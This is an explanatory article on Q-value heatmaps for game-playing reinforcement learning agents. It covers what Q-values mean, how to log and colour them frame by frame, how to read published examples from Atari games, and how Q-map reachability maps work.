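# Q-value heatmaps: showing what a video-game agent expects from each action, frame by frame

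## What a Q-value is and which pictures are called heatmaps

Some game-playing programs assign each available action a Q-value, or action value, which estimates how much score will follow if the program takes that action now. These programs recompute their Q-values many times a second and usually take the action with the highest one. Researchers record the values and draw them as coloured displays, often called heatmaps, to see how much score the program predicted for each action and why it moved as it did. They also use the word "heatmap" for pictures that look similar but show something else.

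### Reward and return

These programs come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. At each step of play, the agent receives the game picture and chooses an action. The game then returns a new picture and a reward, which in Atari games is normally the change in score. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes an agent that received only the pixels, the list of actions and the score. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. Most of the tunnel's benefit comes well after the digging, so an agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason to prefer it.

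The quantity that takes the later benefit into account is the return: the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counted for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 40 steps ahead is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, now. The Atari screen changes 60 times a second, and agents typically choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so 40 steps take less than three seconds. A reward 69 steps ahead, or just under five seconds, is worth about half its full value.

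For many years the usual discount factor was 0.99. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.997 instead, because a lower factor changes which strategy counts as best, and even an agent that followed that strategy perfectly would miss some of the available score. At 0.997, a reward 40 steps away is worth 0.89 of its full value, and a reward loses half its weight in about 15 seconds. Two agents can therefore produce quite different Q-values for the same moment of the same game just because they discount differently.

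### Q-value, state value, advantage and action gap

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Textbooks also use the term for the true average return, which is usually unknown, but a heatmap shows the estimate.

The state value V(s) is the estimated return from the situation as a whole. For an agent that always takes its best-rated action, the state value equals the highest Q-value. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state value. The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value, and the action gap is the difference between the two highest Q-values.

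For example, an agent in a shooting game might have three actions, with γ set to 0.99. If it fires now, the shot will earn a reward of 1 after 40 steps. If it waits, it can fire at the next step and earn the same reward one step later. If it moves left, it runs into an enemy and the game ends with no further reward.

| Action | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.669 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.662 | −0.007 |
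| Move left | 0 | −0.669 |

The state value is 0.669, the greedy action is to fire, and the action gap is only 0.007. Firing is clearly right, but the gap is small because the Q-value of waiting is the expected return if the agent waits for a single step and then plays properly again, which delays firing by only one step.

Real agents show the same pattern. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement on the submarine game Seaquest, in which the average Q-value was 15 and the average action gap was 0.04. With gaps that small, a slight change in the estimates is enough to change the greedy action. In the shooting game Phoenix, Clark and colleagues found that their agent's greedy action changed from one step to the next 36.6% of the time, even though its gaps were comparatively wide, averaging 0.282.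 When they removed one component of its training, the average gap fell to 0.055 and the greedy action changed at 47.7% of steps. A small action gap on a display may therefore mean that the choice hardly matters at that instant, and is not by itself a sign that the agent is confused.

An agent does not always take the greedy action. Many agents choose at random in a small share of steps, mainly to explore during training, and researchers sometimes keep a little of this randomness during testing.

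### The Bellman equation and the deep Q-network

An agent could in principle estimate Q-values by playing every game to its end and adding up the rewards. The usual method, Q-learning, gets by with one step at a time, thanks to a relation called the Bellman equation. In words: under the best possible play, the value of an action equals the reward it brings at once, plus γ times the value of the best action in the situation that follows, averaged over whatever chance may do. In symbols:

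Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and E is the average. One step after firing in the shooting example, the reward is 39 steps away and the best Q-value is 0.676. Firing brings no immediate reward, so its value is 0 + 0.99 × 0.676, which is 0.669 as before.

Q-learning turns the equation into a training rule. After each step, once the reward and the next situation are known, the algorithm calculates the right-hand side and shifts the Q-value it had predicted a little towards it. The right-hand side contains another of the agent's own estimates, so an error in one Q-value can spread to others.

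A table of Q-values for every possible screen would be impossibly large. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced it with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program shrinks each colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, converts it to grey and crops it to 84 by 84. It then stacks the four most recent frames into one input, because a single frame leaves out information such as which way a ball is moving. Two layers of small image filters and a layer of 256 units process the stack. The last layer outputs one Q-value for each valid action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

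A DQN gives the Q-values for all actions in one pass, while some earlier designs took the action as an input along with the picture and had to run the network once per action. Anyone who wants to draw the Q-values can therefore save the DQN's whole output at each decision.

Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training, so that one set of learning parameters would suit games with very different scoring. A Q-value from such an agent is therefore a discounted count of scoring events, not points, and a large bonus adds no more to it than a small one.

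### Three kinds of heatmap

An action-by-frame heatmap is a grid with one row per action and one column per frame. Each cell's colour shows the Q-value, the return the agent expected from that action at that moment. Mnih and colleagues published a simpler related plot, a single curve of predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest.

A spatial value map colours each place on the screen or board by a value the agent assigns to it. For instance, the map might show the state value the network outputs when the player's submarine is at each position in turn. A patch of empty water may be bright because it is a good position to shoot from.

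A saliency map is also drawn over the game picture, and at a glance it is easy to mistake for a Q-value heatmap. Its colours show how much each part of the picture affects an output, such as the Q-value of firing. Empty water would normally be dark, and an approaching enemy might be bright whether it raised or lowered that Q-value. Gozlan and Goldman (2026) point out in *SPOTting the Future* that methods that score the influence of inputs explain only one time step and leave out how the decision affects what happens later.

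Action-by-frame heatmaps and spatial value maps show the agent's value estimates. Only the saliency map relates to what the agent perceives. If all the Q-values in a grid rise in the frame where an enemy appears, the grid doesn't establish that the enemy's pixels caused the rise, because something else on the screen may have changed in the same frame. Claiming that "the agent has seen the enemy" requires a different kind of evidence.

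The word "heatmap" also refers to other kinds of pictures. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) includes heatmaps for the game Montezuma's Revenge that show how often the agent selected multi-step skills in each room at successive stages of training. The colour represents this frequency, so a bright cell does not directly indicate expected score.

### Which agents have Q-values to show

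Gozlan and Goldman sort deep reinforcement learning agents into value-based, policy-based and actor-critic methods. Value-based agents, such as the DQN, estimate Q-values and use them to choose actions, so an action-by-frame heatmap shows the numbers behind each choice. A purely policy-based agent learns the probability of each action directly, so it has no values to plot.

Actor-critic agents combine a policy, the actor, with a value estimate, the critic. The critic usually estimates only the state value, V(s). During training, the algorithm computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which estimates the advantage of the action just taken but gives no values for the other actions. The state values can be plotted as a curve or a spatial map. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), however, uses a version of PPO, a common actor-critic method, whose critic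 outputs a Q-value for every action.

A grid of action probabilities can look just like a grid of Q-values, but the two are not interchangeable. Gozlan and Goldman convert Q-values into probabilities so that they can treat all agents alike. They use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by the total. In the shooting example, this gives 40% for firing, 40% for waiting and 20% for moving left, whereas a greedy agent with those Q-values would fire every time.

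Agents that search ahead, such as those that play Go and chess by exploring a tree of moves, compute action values during the search by averaging the outcomes of the continuations they try. These values depend on how long the search ran, and an action that the search never tried has no searched value. The network's output does not contain these values, so anyone who wants to display them has to save the search results at each move.

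General-purpose language models now play video games too, but they don't output Q-values. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a model looks at screenshots and replies with a single key press or mouse action, a fixed sequence of them, or a short program that keeps playing without further input from the model. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the system succeeded in 68.6% of real-time episodes across 120 browser games, where one episode may include several attempts at a game. The agents in the online tests of *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) also look at the current frame and choose the next action or a short run of actions. A language model computes probabilities for its next piece of text, but these measure how likely the text is and don't estimate future score. Someone could ask the model to rate each button out of ten, but the ratings would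 be more text and might have played no part in its choice.

Value-based agents are still in active use. Nagarajan and colleagues improved the performance of both the DQN and a successor, the implicit quantile network (IQN), on 57 Atari games. IQN predicts a range of possible returns for each action. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, which replaces the DQN's store of past experience with many copies of the game running in parallel. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses PQN as its value-based agent. Clark and colleagues' agent, Beyond the Rainbow, trains on a desktop computer and has completed the final level of Super Mario Galaxy and won races on Rainbow Road, a notoriously difficult Mario Kart Wii track. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, beat IQN and the older DQN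 descendant Rainbow on ten especially difficult Atari games, and matched DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns partly from imagined play.

Beyond the Rainbow, a newer design, adds to its training target a term based on how probable its own policy makes each action, so its Q-values are not plain forecasts of discounted reward. Like many agents, it also uses a "dueling" network, which builds each Q-value from two outputs called value and advantage. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that in practice the "value" output serves as the mean of the Q-values, and the "advantage" output measures each action's difference from that mean. In the shooting example the mean is 0.444, so firing would get an "advantage" of 0.225, when its true advantage is 0. Anyone plotting advantages from such a network should compute them from the finished Q-values.

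Wayfarer's heatmap needs extra rows because the agent rates multi-step skills, such as crossing a room, alongside single actions. Each Q-value is an average over randomly sampled points in the predicted range of returns, so running the network twice on the same frames can give slightly different values. Once Wayfarer selects a skill, a separate network chooses the buttons until the skill ends. That network uses its own Q-values, which estimate progress at the skill rather than the game score. For those frames, a heatmap of the main network's Q-values does not show the values used to choose the action.

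## Recording, drawing and reading the values over a run of frames

To make an action-by-frame heatmap, a researcher lets a trained agent play, saves the Q-values it computes at each decision and colours a grid with them. Drawing the grid takes only a few lines of code. Pairing each set of Q-values with the picture that produced it is harder, as is choosing colours that don't make trivial differences look important.

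### Logging the run

The researcher first switches training off, because an agent that is still learning changes its Q-values for reasons unrelated to the game. In outline, the recording loop is then:

```
frames = game.reset()
for t in range(number_of_steps):
    q = network(frames)            # one Q-value per action
    greedy = argmax(q)
    is_random = random() < epsilon
    action = random_action() if is_random else greedy
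    next_frames, reward, game_over = game.step(action)
    save(t, frames, q, action, is_random, reward, game_over)
    frames = game.reset() if game_over else next_frames
```

Epsilon is the share of random moves. The "save" line stores the frames the network used to compute q. Storing next_frames instead would pair each picture with the Q-values of the previous decision, so the agent would seem to react late.

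Mnih and colleagues left 5% of moves random when they tested their agents. At 15 decisions a second, that means a random move about every 1.3 seconds, and a viewer who doesn't know this may invent reasons for those moves. The log should include the is_random flag, because a random draw sometimes picks the action with the highest Q-value, and comparing the action with the Q-values would miss those cases.

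The game software may also override the agent. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes a setting in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, that rejects the agent's action with probability 0.25 on each frame. The game may then carry out a different action from the one in the log.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, recorded 10,000 steps for each of their Pac-Man agents, or about 11 minutes of play. They left out the first 250 frames of each game, during which the Atari version ignores the controls. They also made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it could choose actions. Without a measure like this, a deterministic game unfolds the same way every time. Saving the Q-values for all nine actions,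 rather than only the highest, takes little storage. For a recording of this length, they take less than half a megabyte, while the stacked input pictures take about 280 megabytes.

*The Atari Data Scraper* (2021) describes a project that collects data on an agent at every time step, including the number of the action taken. Most readers won't know what the action numbers mean, so a log for a heatmap also needs the action names. The log should also include the score before any clipping, the moments when the agent loses a life, and the discount factor, which readers need to interpret the size of a Q-value.

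### Matching columns to frames

An Atari agent usually decides on every fourth frame, so its heatmap has one column per decision rather than one per screen frame. Each column corresponds to the newest frame in the stack that the network received. If the grid runs beneath a video, the current column should stay highlighted until the next decision. Huber and colleagues overlaid saliency maps on their videos and blended each map gradually into the next to reduce flicker. Blending Q-values this way would display values that the network never computed.

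Frame skipping also delays the agent's response. If an enemy appears one frame after a decision, it can't affect the Q-values until three frames later, a twentieth of a second. So a rise in the Q-values that starts one column after the enemy appears isn't evidence that the agent was slow to recognise it.

The stack reaches further back in some programs than in others. Mnih and colleagues' agent receives only every fourth frame, so its four stacked pictures go back twelve frames, or a fifth of a second. Huber and colleagues describe a stack of the four latest frames, which goes back only three. In either case, an object that has just left the screen can still affect the Q-values until the last frame showing it leaves the stack.

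The viewer may see objects that the agent doesn't. The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and Mnih and colleagues noticed that an agent given every fourth frame never saw them, so they used every third frame for that game. Someone watching the full video of an agent with the four-frame interval would see it walk into a laser with no change in its Q-values, and might conclude that it had misjudged the danger, when the laser was never in its input.

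Atari Pac-Man doesn't draw every object in every frame, and people in Huber and colleagues' pilot studies complained about the flicker. The researchers then displayed the brighter of each pixel's last two values, which steadied the picture but let red pellets show through blue ghosts. A safer layout shows the viewer a clean picture, with the frames that went into the network in a small panel beside it.

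Time labels should be in seconds, because frame counts can be ambiguous. Mnih and colleagues' Seaquest curve covers 30 frames, which is two seconds if they are the frames the agent saw and half a second if they are screen frames.

### What clipping does to the numbers

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 during training also limits the range of correct Q-values. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step would have a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. With that γ, a Q-value above 100 must be wrong, and correct values are usually far lower because most steps bring no reward.

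An agent trained on clipped rewards gets the same reward for eating a Pac-Man ghost, worth 200 to 1,600 points, as for eating a pellet, worth 10. A bright cell beside a ghost therefore can't reflect the ghost's higher score. Huber and colleagues instead divided the score by 10, so their standard agent received 1 for a pellet and 160 for the fourth ghost in a row. The colour bar for their agent would be in units of 10 points.

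When skipping frames, if the program adds up the rewards from four frames and then clips the total, two bricks knocked out within those frames count as one.

### Choosing the colours

The simplest method colours each cell by its raw Q-value, using one scale for the whole recording. The viewer can see the values rise as a good position builds up, but can hardly see the differences between actions. If 256 shades cover the range from 0 to 20, each shade spans 0.08, which is twice the average action gap on Seaquest. The two best actions would often have the same colour.

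When the heatmap is coloured by advantage, the best action in each column gets 0 and the others get negative numbers. This makes the differences between actions easier to see, but it hides any rise or fall that all actions share.

Some displays rescale each column separately, giving the lowest Q-value the darkest colour and the highest the brightest. Every column then uses the full palette, even when its Q-values barely differ. The table below compares the methods on two frames. The Q-values in frame A are invented, and those in frame B come from a published Pong example. For the table's last column, both frames belong to an imaginary episode with Q-values from −0.9 to 20.1.

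| Frame and action | Q-value | Advantage | Rescaled within the frame | Rescaled over the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, up | 20.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, stay | 20.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| A, down | 19.9 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.990 |
| B, up | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.076 |
| B, down | −0.9 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

When the values are rescaled within each frame, "up" gets the brightest colour and "down" the darkest in both frames. But choosing "down" lowers the expected return by only about 1% in frame A, while in frame B it turns a probable point into a probable loss. Rescaling over the episode hides this important difference in frame B, because the gap of 1.6 takes up less than 8% of the palette and a viewer would see two nearly identical dark cells. A raw scale fitted to the same episode would produce the same colours, with different numbers on the colour bar.

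Advantages work best here because they keep the differences of 0.2 and 1.6 in proportion. But they don't show that frame A is a far better position than frame B. A good solution is to draw the state value as a curve or a single strip along the top, with a grid of advantages beneath it on one fixed scale for the whole recording.

Rarely used actions can spoil a fixed color scale, because a single row of very low Q-values can use up most of the palette. Huber and colleagues found that two of their three Pac-Man agents were clearly biased against certain actions, whose Q-values might be arbitrarily low because the agents had seldom tried them. Cutting the scale off at a reasonable loss and putting a small mark in every cell beyond it helps.

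Softmax percentages are another option. For frame A they are 37%, 33% and 30%, and for frame B 83% and 17%, so the two frames do look different. However, the percentages depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designers had divided all rewards by ten, every column would look closer to a tie, even though the agent would choose the same actions.

Readers can seldom identify the chosen action from colour alone, so the grid needs an outline around that cell, with a different outline for random moves. Rewards belong on the line between two columns, because the reward arrives after the decision on the left and before the one on the right. Similar actions, such as "left" and "up-left", are easier to compare in neighbouring rows. The palette should run from dark to light so people who confuse certain hues can still read it. Huber and colleagues had to turn colour-blind volunteers away from their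 study because saliency maps are not designed for them.

### Reading published examples

The best-known examples are curves or sets of values for single frames. Anyone can redraw them as a grid, but a state-value curve contains only the highest Q-value at each moment, so it yields a single strip. Filling in the other rows requires running an agent again.

In Mnih and colleagues' Seaquest clip, the predicted value jumps when an enemy appears on the left of the screen. The agent fires a torpedo, and the value peaks just before the torpedo hits. Once the enemy has gone, the value falls back to roughly where it started.

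The value rises before the reward arrives, which supports the claim that the agent anticipates it. The network has learned that more score tends to follow situations like this one. The fall at the end follows from the Bellman equation and doesn't mean the position has become worse. If the rest of the game is worth 15 throughout, the value one step before the hit is 1 + 0.99 × 15, or 15.85. One step later it is 15, because the agent has already collected the reward and the value counts only future rewards.

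Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) published two further examples in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. In the first, from Breakout, the value is about 17 while the agent clears bricks from the lowest rows, with a small peak for each brick. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top, and passes 23 once the ball is through and can bounce around above the bricks.

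These values can be read as scoring rates. With γ = 0.99 and every brick counting as 1, hitting a brick now and another every six steps gives a return of about 17. A return of 23 requires a brick every four or five steps. Because the clipped reward is the same for every brick, the rise reflects faster scoring rather than the higher point value of the upper rows. The step from 17 to 21 is better evidence of anticipation because it occurs before the ball reaches the top. It doesn't establish that the agent set out to dig a tunnel, since the same rise would occur if the ball had reached that position by luck.

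The second example, from Pong, includes values for individual actions and comes closest to an action-by-frame heatmap. Redrawn as a grid, part of it looks like this:

| Action | Ball approaches | Paddle moves to meet it | Ball nears the opponent's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | about 0.7 | stays high | close to 1 |
| Down | about 0.7 | −0.9 | close to 1 |

At first all the actions have about the same Q-value, which is reasonable because the ball is still far enough away for the agent to correct a wrong move at the next decision.

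The middle column shows a decisive frame. A Q-value assumes that the agent takes one action and then plays normally, so −0.9 for "down" means the agent expects to lose the point if it moves down for just a fifteenth of a second. That prediction could be wrong, and forcing the agent to press "down" in that frame would test it.

In the last column the actions have equal values again, because the ball is beyond the opponent's reach and the agent's paddle can no longer affect the outcome. A grid of advantages would show zeros in both this column and the first, so only a separate state-value strip would show the rise from 0.7 to 1. If the agent expected another rally worth 0.7 to follow, the value just before the point should be well above 1, so these estimates seem to cover little beyond the current point.

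When a position is lost, the values in every row fall and stay down until the life or the game ends. How low they go depends on the rewards. In many Atari games, dying brings no penalty but stops the agent from earning more points, so the Q-values drop towards 0. Huber and colleagues trained one Pac-Man agent with an extra reward of −100 for being eaten, and its Q-values can fall far below 0 in the same kind of danger.

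Low values can also have a harmless cause. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so an agent leading by 20 to 0 can win at most one more point, and its Q-values may be lower than they were at the start. For this reason, the score should appear beside the grid.

### Agents that predict a range of returns

Bellemare and colleagues' agent, C51, estimates how probable each possible return is. It uses 51 fixed levels of return, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10, and its network outputs a probability for every level and every action. The Q-value is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities:

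Q(s, a) = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅₁z₅₁

Here z₁ to z₅₁ are the levels and p₁ to p₅₁ are their probabilities for action a. C51 chooses the action with the highest average, so an ordinary heatmap of its Q-values shows the values it uses to choose but leaves out most of the distribution it predicts. For example, an action certain to return 4 has the same colour as one equally likely to return 8 or 0.

Bellemare and colleagues give an example from a frame of Space Invaders. Three of the available actions include the fire button, and pressing it would release the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The predictions for these actions have a separate peak at 0, the return if the game ends. The predictions for the safe actions are similar to one another, with a slight preference for moving left, which follows the invaders. A grid of averages would show somewhat lower values for the three firing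 actions, but not that they are lower because of a chance of losing the game.

Their appendix contains more examples. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the curves for the actions separate when the agent is under pressure. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, C51 predicts that some actions will be fatal, and a later frame has the caption "The agent has made a huge mistake." A series from Seaquest begins with a two-peaked prediction, continues with a frame in which the submarine might hit a fish, and ends with one in which it certainly will. The captions are the researchers' own interpretations of frames they found interesting. The researchers didn't count how often the moves C51 predicted to be fatal actually were.

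One can draw such predictions over time by giving each action its own panel, with frames running from left to right, returns from bottom to top, and colour showing probability. A dangerous moment then appears as a second band near 0. A more compact version keeps the usual grid of Q-values and adds a second grid showing each action's probability of a return close to 0.

Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution describes randomness in the returns, not uncertainty about the environment, so a wide band doesn't show how uncertain the agent is about its own estimate. Their Pong example shows another way to misread the distribution. Over five consecutive frames around the scoring of a point, C51's prediction has two peaks, because the exact moment when the reward arrives depends on internal details that the screen doesn't show. Past rewards aren't part of the input either, so the agent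 can go on predicting a reward it has already received.

C51 treats every return above 10 as 10, so it could never produce the values of 17 to 23 from the Breakout example. A row that levels off at 10 has reached the top of C51's scale, and the position may still be improving.

### Choosing which frames to draw

A recording of 10,000 decisions makes a grid far too wide to read, so most displays show a few short extracts. One way to select them is to look for frames in which the Q-values are far apart. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a situation as the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values:

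I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

By this measure, frame A in the colour table scores 0.2 and frame B scores 1.6. Their algorithm is run on 50 of the agent's games and keeps the five most important situations found so far. Each becomes a clip of 40 steps, including 10 after the important one, so that viewers can see how the situation arose and what the agent did. After choosing a situation, the algorithm skips the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap. If it chooses the start of a crisis, it may therefore miss the peak a few steps later.

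The five clips may also show five versions of the same event. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the collection, and replaces that one only if the new situation is more important. A less important but different scene can then stay in the collection.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, people shown HIGHLIGHTS clips were more likely to pick the better of two Pac-Man agents than people shown random clips. The clips showed only the game, not the Q-values, so the result supports using Q-values to choose clips but doesn't show whether people understand the values.

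Huber and colleagues had to change the importance formula when they applied it to a DQN. Amir and Amir's Pac-Man had at most four actions, while the Atari version has nine, some of them nearly interchangeable. The lowest Q-value was no longer informative because the agent had hardly tried some actions. Huber and colleagues replaced it with the second-highest, which makes importance equal to the action gap. They also ranked all the situations in a finished recording before choosing any, so an early moment in a crisis no longer keeps its peak from being chosen.

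The new formula has its own weakness, which appears when two actions have the same effect. Atari Pong, for example, lets the player move up with or without the fire button. In the decisive frame above, both versions of "up" should have a high Q-value, so the action gap would be close to zero and the formula would miss the frame, even though a wrong move there loses the point. Merging equivalent actions before calculating the spread would solve this and remove some of the duplicate rows from the grid.

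Both formulas depend on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may fail to recognise situations that people consider important, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. For example, if an agent rates all its actions equally as it walks into a ghost, the spread is zero and the algorithm will not select that moment, even if it is the agent's worst mistake.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) presents a method that generates new game pictures to meet a chosen goal, such as the largest possible difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. With that goal, the method produced a diver close to the pipe that refills the air supply for the diving game Name This Game, and a fighter low on health with enemies on both sides for Kung Fu Master. These pictures suggest what the network treats as critical, but the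 agent may never meet such situations in play.

Selected frames are also unrepresentative by design. Someone who sees only the frames with the widest spreads will think that the choice of action matters a great deal in nearly every frame. A few randomly chosen extracts, labelled as random, show what the values look like the rest of the time.

### Tools and further examples

*ChainerRL Visualizer* (Ishikawa, 2019) presents a tool that does much of this work for agents built with the ChainerRL library. The user supplies the agent, the game and a list of action names, and the program opens a page in a web browser. There the user can run an episode, step backwards and forwards through it, and see the network's outputs at every step. For an agent that learns Q-values, the tool shows the prediction for each action, as *ChainerRL* (2019) illustrates. For an actor-critic agent, it shows action probabilities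 and a state value. It can also plot C51-style distributions.

Ishikawa described the tool as a beta version without enough features for deep analysis. It expects a ChainerRL agent, so a newer agent such as PQN needs an adapter, and the recording loop above may be less work than writing one.

*DQNViz*, by Wang, Gou and colleagues, concentrates on actions and rewards during training. The system draws a game of Breakout as a row of coloured marks, one for each action, with further marks for random moves, points and the end of the game. *RLInspect* (2024), a paper on a later visual tool, lists four linked views in DQNViz: statistics, epochs, trajectories and segments.

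DQNViz can also search 25,000 steps for a pattern and replay the matches as video. The user writes the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for sequences of symbols. With 0 for staying still, 2 for right and 3 for left, the expression (20\*30\*){5,} matches every stretch in which the paddle moves right and then left, with or without pauses, at least five times in a row. Another expression matches five or more successive hits on 7-point bricks, which happens when the ball is bouncing around near the top.

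These searches found agents stuck in repeated movements until a random move freed them, and other random moves that interrupted a good manoeuvre and made the agent lose a life. Wang and colleagues therefore used pattern detection to control when random moves occur. Over ten runs of 25,000 steps, the agent averaged a total reward of 4,899 with 503 random moves. With random moves at a fixed rate of 5%, it made 1,269 and collected 4,199. At a fixed 2%, it made 492, about as many as with pattern detection, but collected only 3,781. A DQNViz-style row of actions under a Q-value grid would show whether a sudden fall in the values followed the agent's own choice or a random move.

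*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five toolkits for visual analysis. One of them, PolicyExplainer, shows an overview of the agent's actions, rewards and value function. It also answers questions such as why the agent did not take a different action, naming the features of the situation that affected the choice.

*Action Q-Transformer* (2023) shows frames from Kung Fu Master and Boxing with the names and Q-values of four actions, along with the action the agent selected. Two Boxing frames contrast a moment when neither fighter can reach the other with one when the agent can score. Each set of values could fill part of one column in an action-by-frame heatmap. But both agents have 18 actions, so a reader can't tell how close the other 14 came to being selected.

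## Maps that colour places and situations by value

An action-by-frame heatmap can show that an agent expected more from going left than from going right, but not which parts of the level it rated highly. Spatial value maps put the numbers on the level itself. The two kinds look alike, but a state-value map colours each place by the value of being there, while a reachability map colours it by how easily the agent can get there from its current position.

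An example is a corridor of six squares, with the agent in square 2 and a coin worth 1 in square 6. The game ends when the agent takes the coin, and γ is 0.9.

| Map | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | game over |
| Reachability | 1 | agent | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The state values rise towards the coin and don't depend on where the agent is. The reachability values fall with distance from the agent, change whenever it moves, and would be the same without the coin. Both rows contain 0.73 because both values are for the same four-step trip from square 2 to square 6.

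If a map has no caption, comparing two frames a second apart usually shows which kind it is, because the bright area of a reachability map moves with the player.

### How Q-map works

Q-map is a neural network that produces reachability maps directly from game frames (Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev, 2020, *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*). It takes a stack of recent frames and outputs a small image, called a Q-frame, for each action. Each cell of a Q-frame represents a place on the screen and holds the Q-value of that action for an agent whose only aim is to reach that place.

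Reaching the place pays 1 and ends the imaginary task, and nothing else pays anything. A place that the agent can reach in k steps therefore has the value γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, a value of 1 means that the agent will be there after one step, 0.9 means two steps, and 0.53 means about seven. A value of 0 means that the agent can't get there at all, for instance because the cell is inside a wall. The formula for turning a value Q back into steps is:

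k = 1 + ln Q / ln γ

To travel to a place, the agent compares the values at that place's cell across all the Q-frames and takes the action with the highest one. A single map can be drawn by keeping only the highest value at each cell. That map doesn't show which action to take, so Pardo and colleagues also drew mazes in which the colour of each place shows the first action towards it.

Converting values to steps works best for nearby places. An error of 0.02 in the value of a place three steps away shifts the estimate by about a fifth of a step. For a place 30 steps away, whose correct value is 0.047, the same error can put the estimate anywhere from 27 to 35 steps. Chance also complicates the conversion. If the agent reaches a place at once half the time and otherwise never reaches it, the place has a value of 0.5, which converts to seven or eight steps.

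Ordinary Q-learning uses each step of play to correct one Q-value. Q-map uses it to correct a whole Q-frame, because a record of where a move took the player is informative about every possible destination. The update runs as follows:

1. The program runs the network on the frames that followed the move, and keeps the highest value at each cell across the actions.
2. It cuts off any values below 0 or above 1, which must be errors.
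3. It multiplies everything by γ, because each place was one step further away before the move.
4. It sets the cell where the player landed to 1.
5. It adjusts the network so that, for the frames before the move, the Q-frame of the chosen action comes closer to this target.

Suppose the player steps right, and from the new position the network gives a ladder a value of 0.81, which corresponds to three steps away. The target for "right" at the ladder's cell then becomes 0.73, or four steps. The move also provides a target for every other cell, so one move in a 16 by 16 maze produces 256 targets.

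An earlier paper, *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration* (2018), sets the target to 0 everywhere for moves that end the game. A dark area may therefore be one the agent can enter only by a route that usually kills it. In the same paper, Pardo and colleagues warn that the values can become quite unreliable beyond several steps, especially when other things on the screen are moving.

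Step 4 requires the player's coordinates, which the researchers read from the game's memory in their video-game experiments. The network receives only the frames.

### What the maps showed about each network

Pardo and colleagues first compared three networks on mazes with exactly one path between any two points. All three learned from the same set of roughly one million moves in 2,317 mazes. Two were versions of Q-map. The third received the goal as a green pixel in its input and returned four Q-values for that goal alone, so it had to be run once per cell to draw a map. The researchers then tested the networks on ten new mazes, counting how often the highest-rated action was the right first move across all pairs of start and goal.

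The best network, a Q-map that kept the picture at full size in every layer, got 99% of these first moves right. The other Q-map compressed the picture in a narrow layer, and its choices were reliable only for places close to the agent.

The network with the goal in its input produced a gradient that faded evenly outwards from the agent and ignored the walls. It had evidently learned to locate the agent and to rate distant places lower, but not that a wall forces a detour. A success rate alone would not have revealed this gap. A casual viewer could also miss it, because the same gradient would be nearly correct in an empty room. One quick check is to compare two cells on opposite sides of a wall, since their values should usually differ sharply. Pardo and colleagues say all three networks commonly produced this gradient at some stage of training, so it may result from too little training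 as much as from poor design.

The 99% figure is for first moves, not step counts. In these mazes, all goals beyond the same exit require the same first move, so a network can choose correctly even when its distance estimate is off by several steps.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box around a small warehouse. The goals were positions for the box, so the map showed where the box could go. A square right beside the player might be dark because the player cannot push the box there. On new puzzles of 10 by 10 squares, Q-map had a nearly perfect success rate. Two slightly larger networks that took the goal as input did worse. One of them, trained on randomly chosen goals, improved quickly at first and then got worse.

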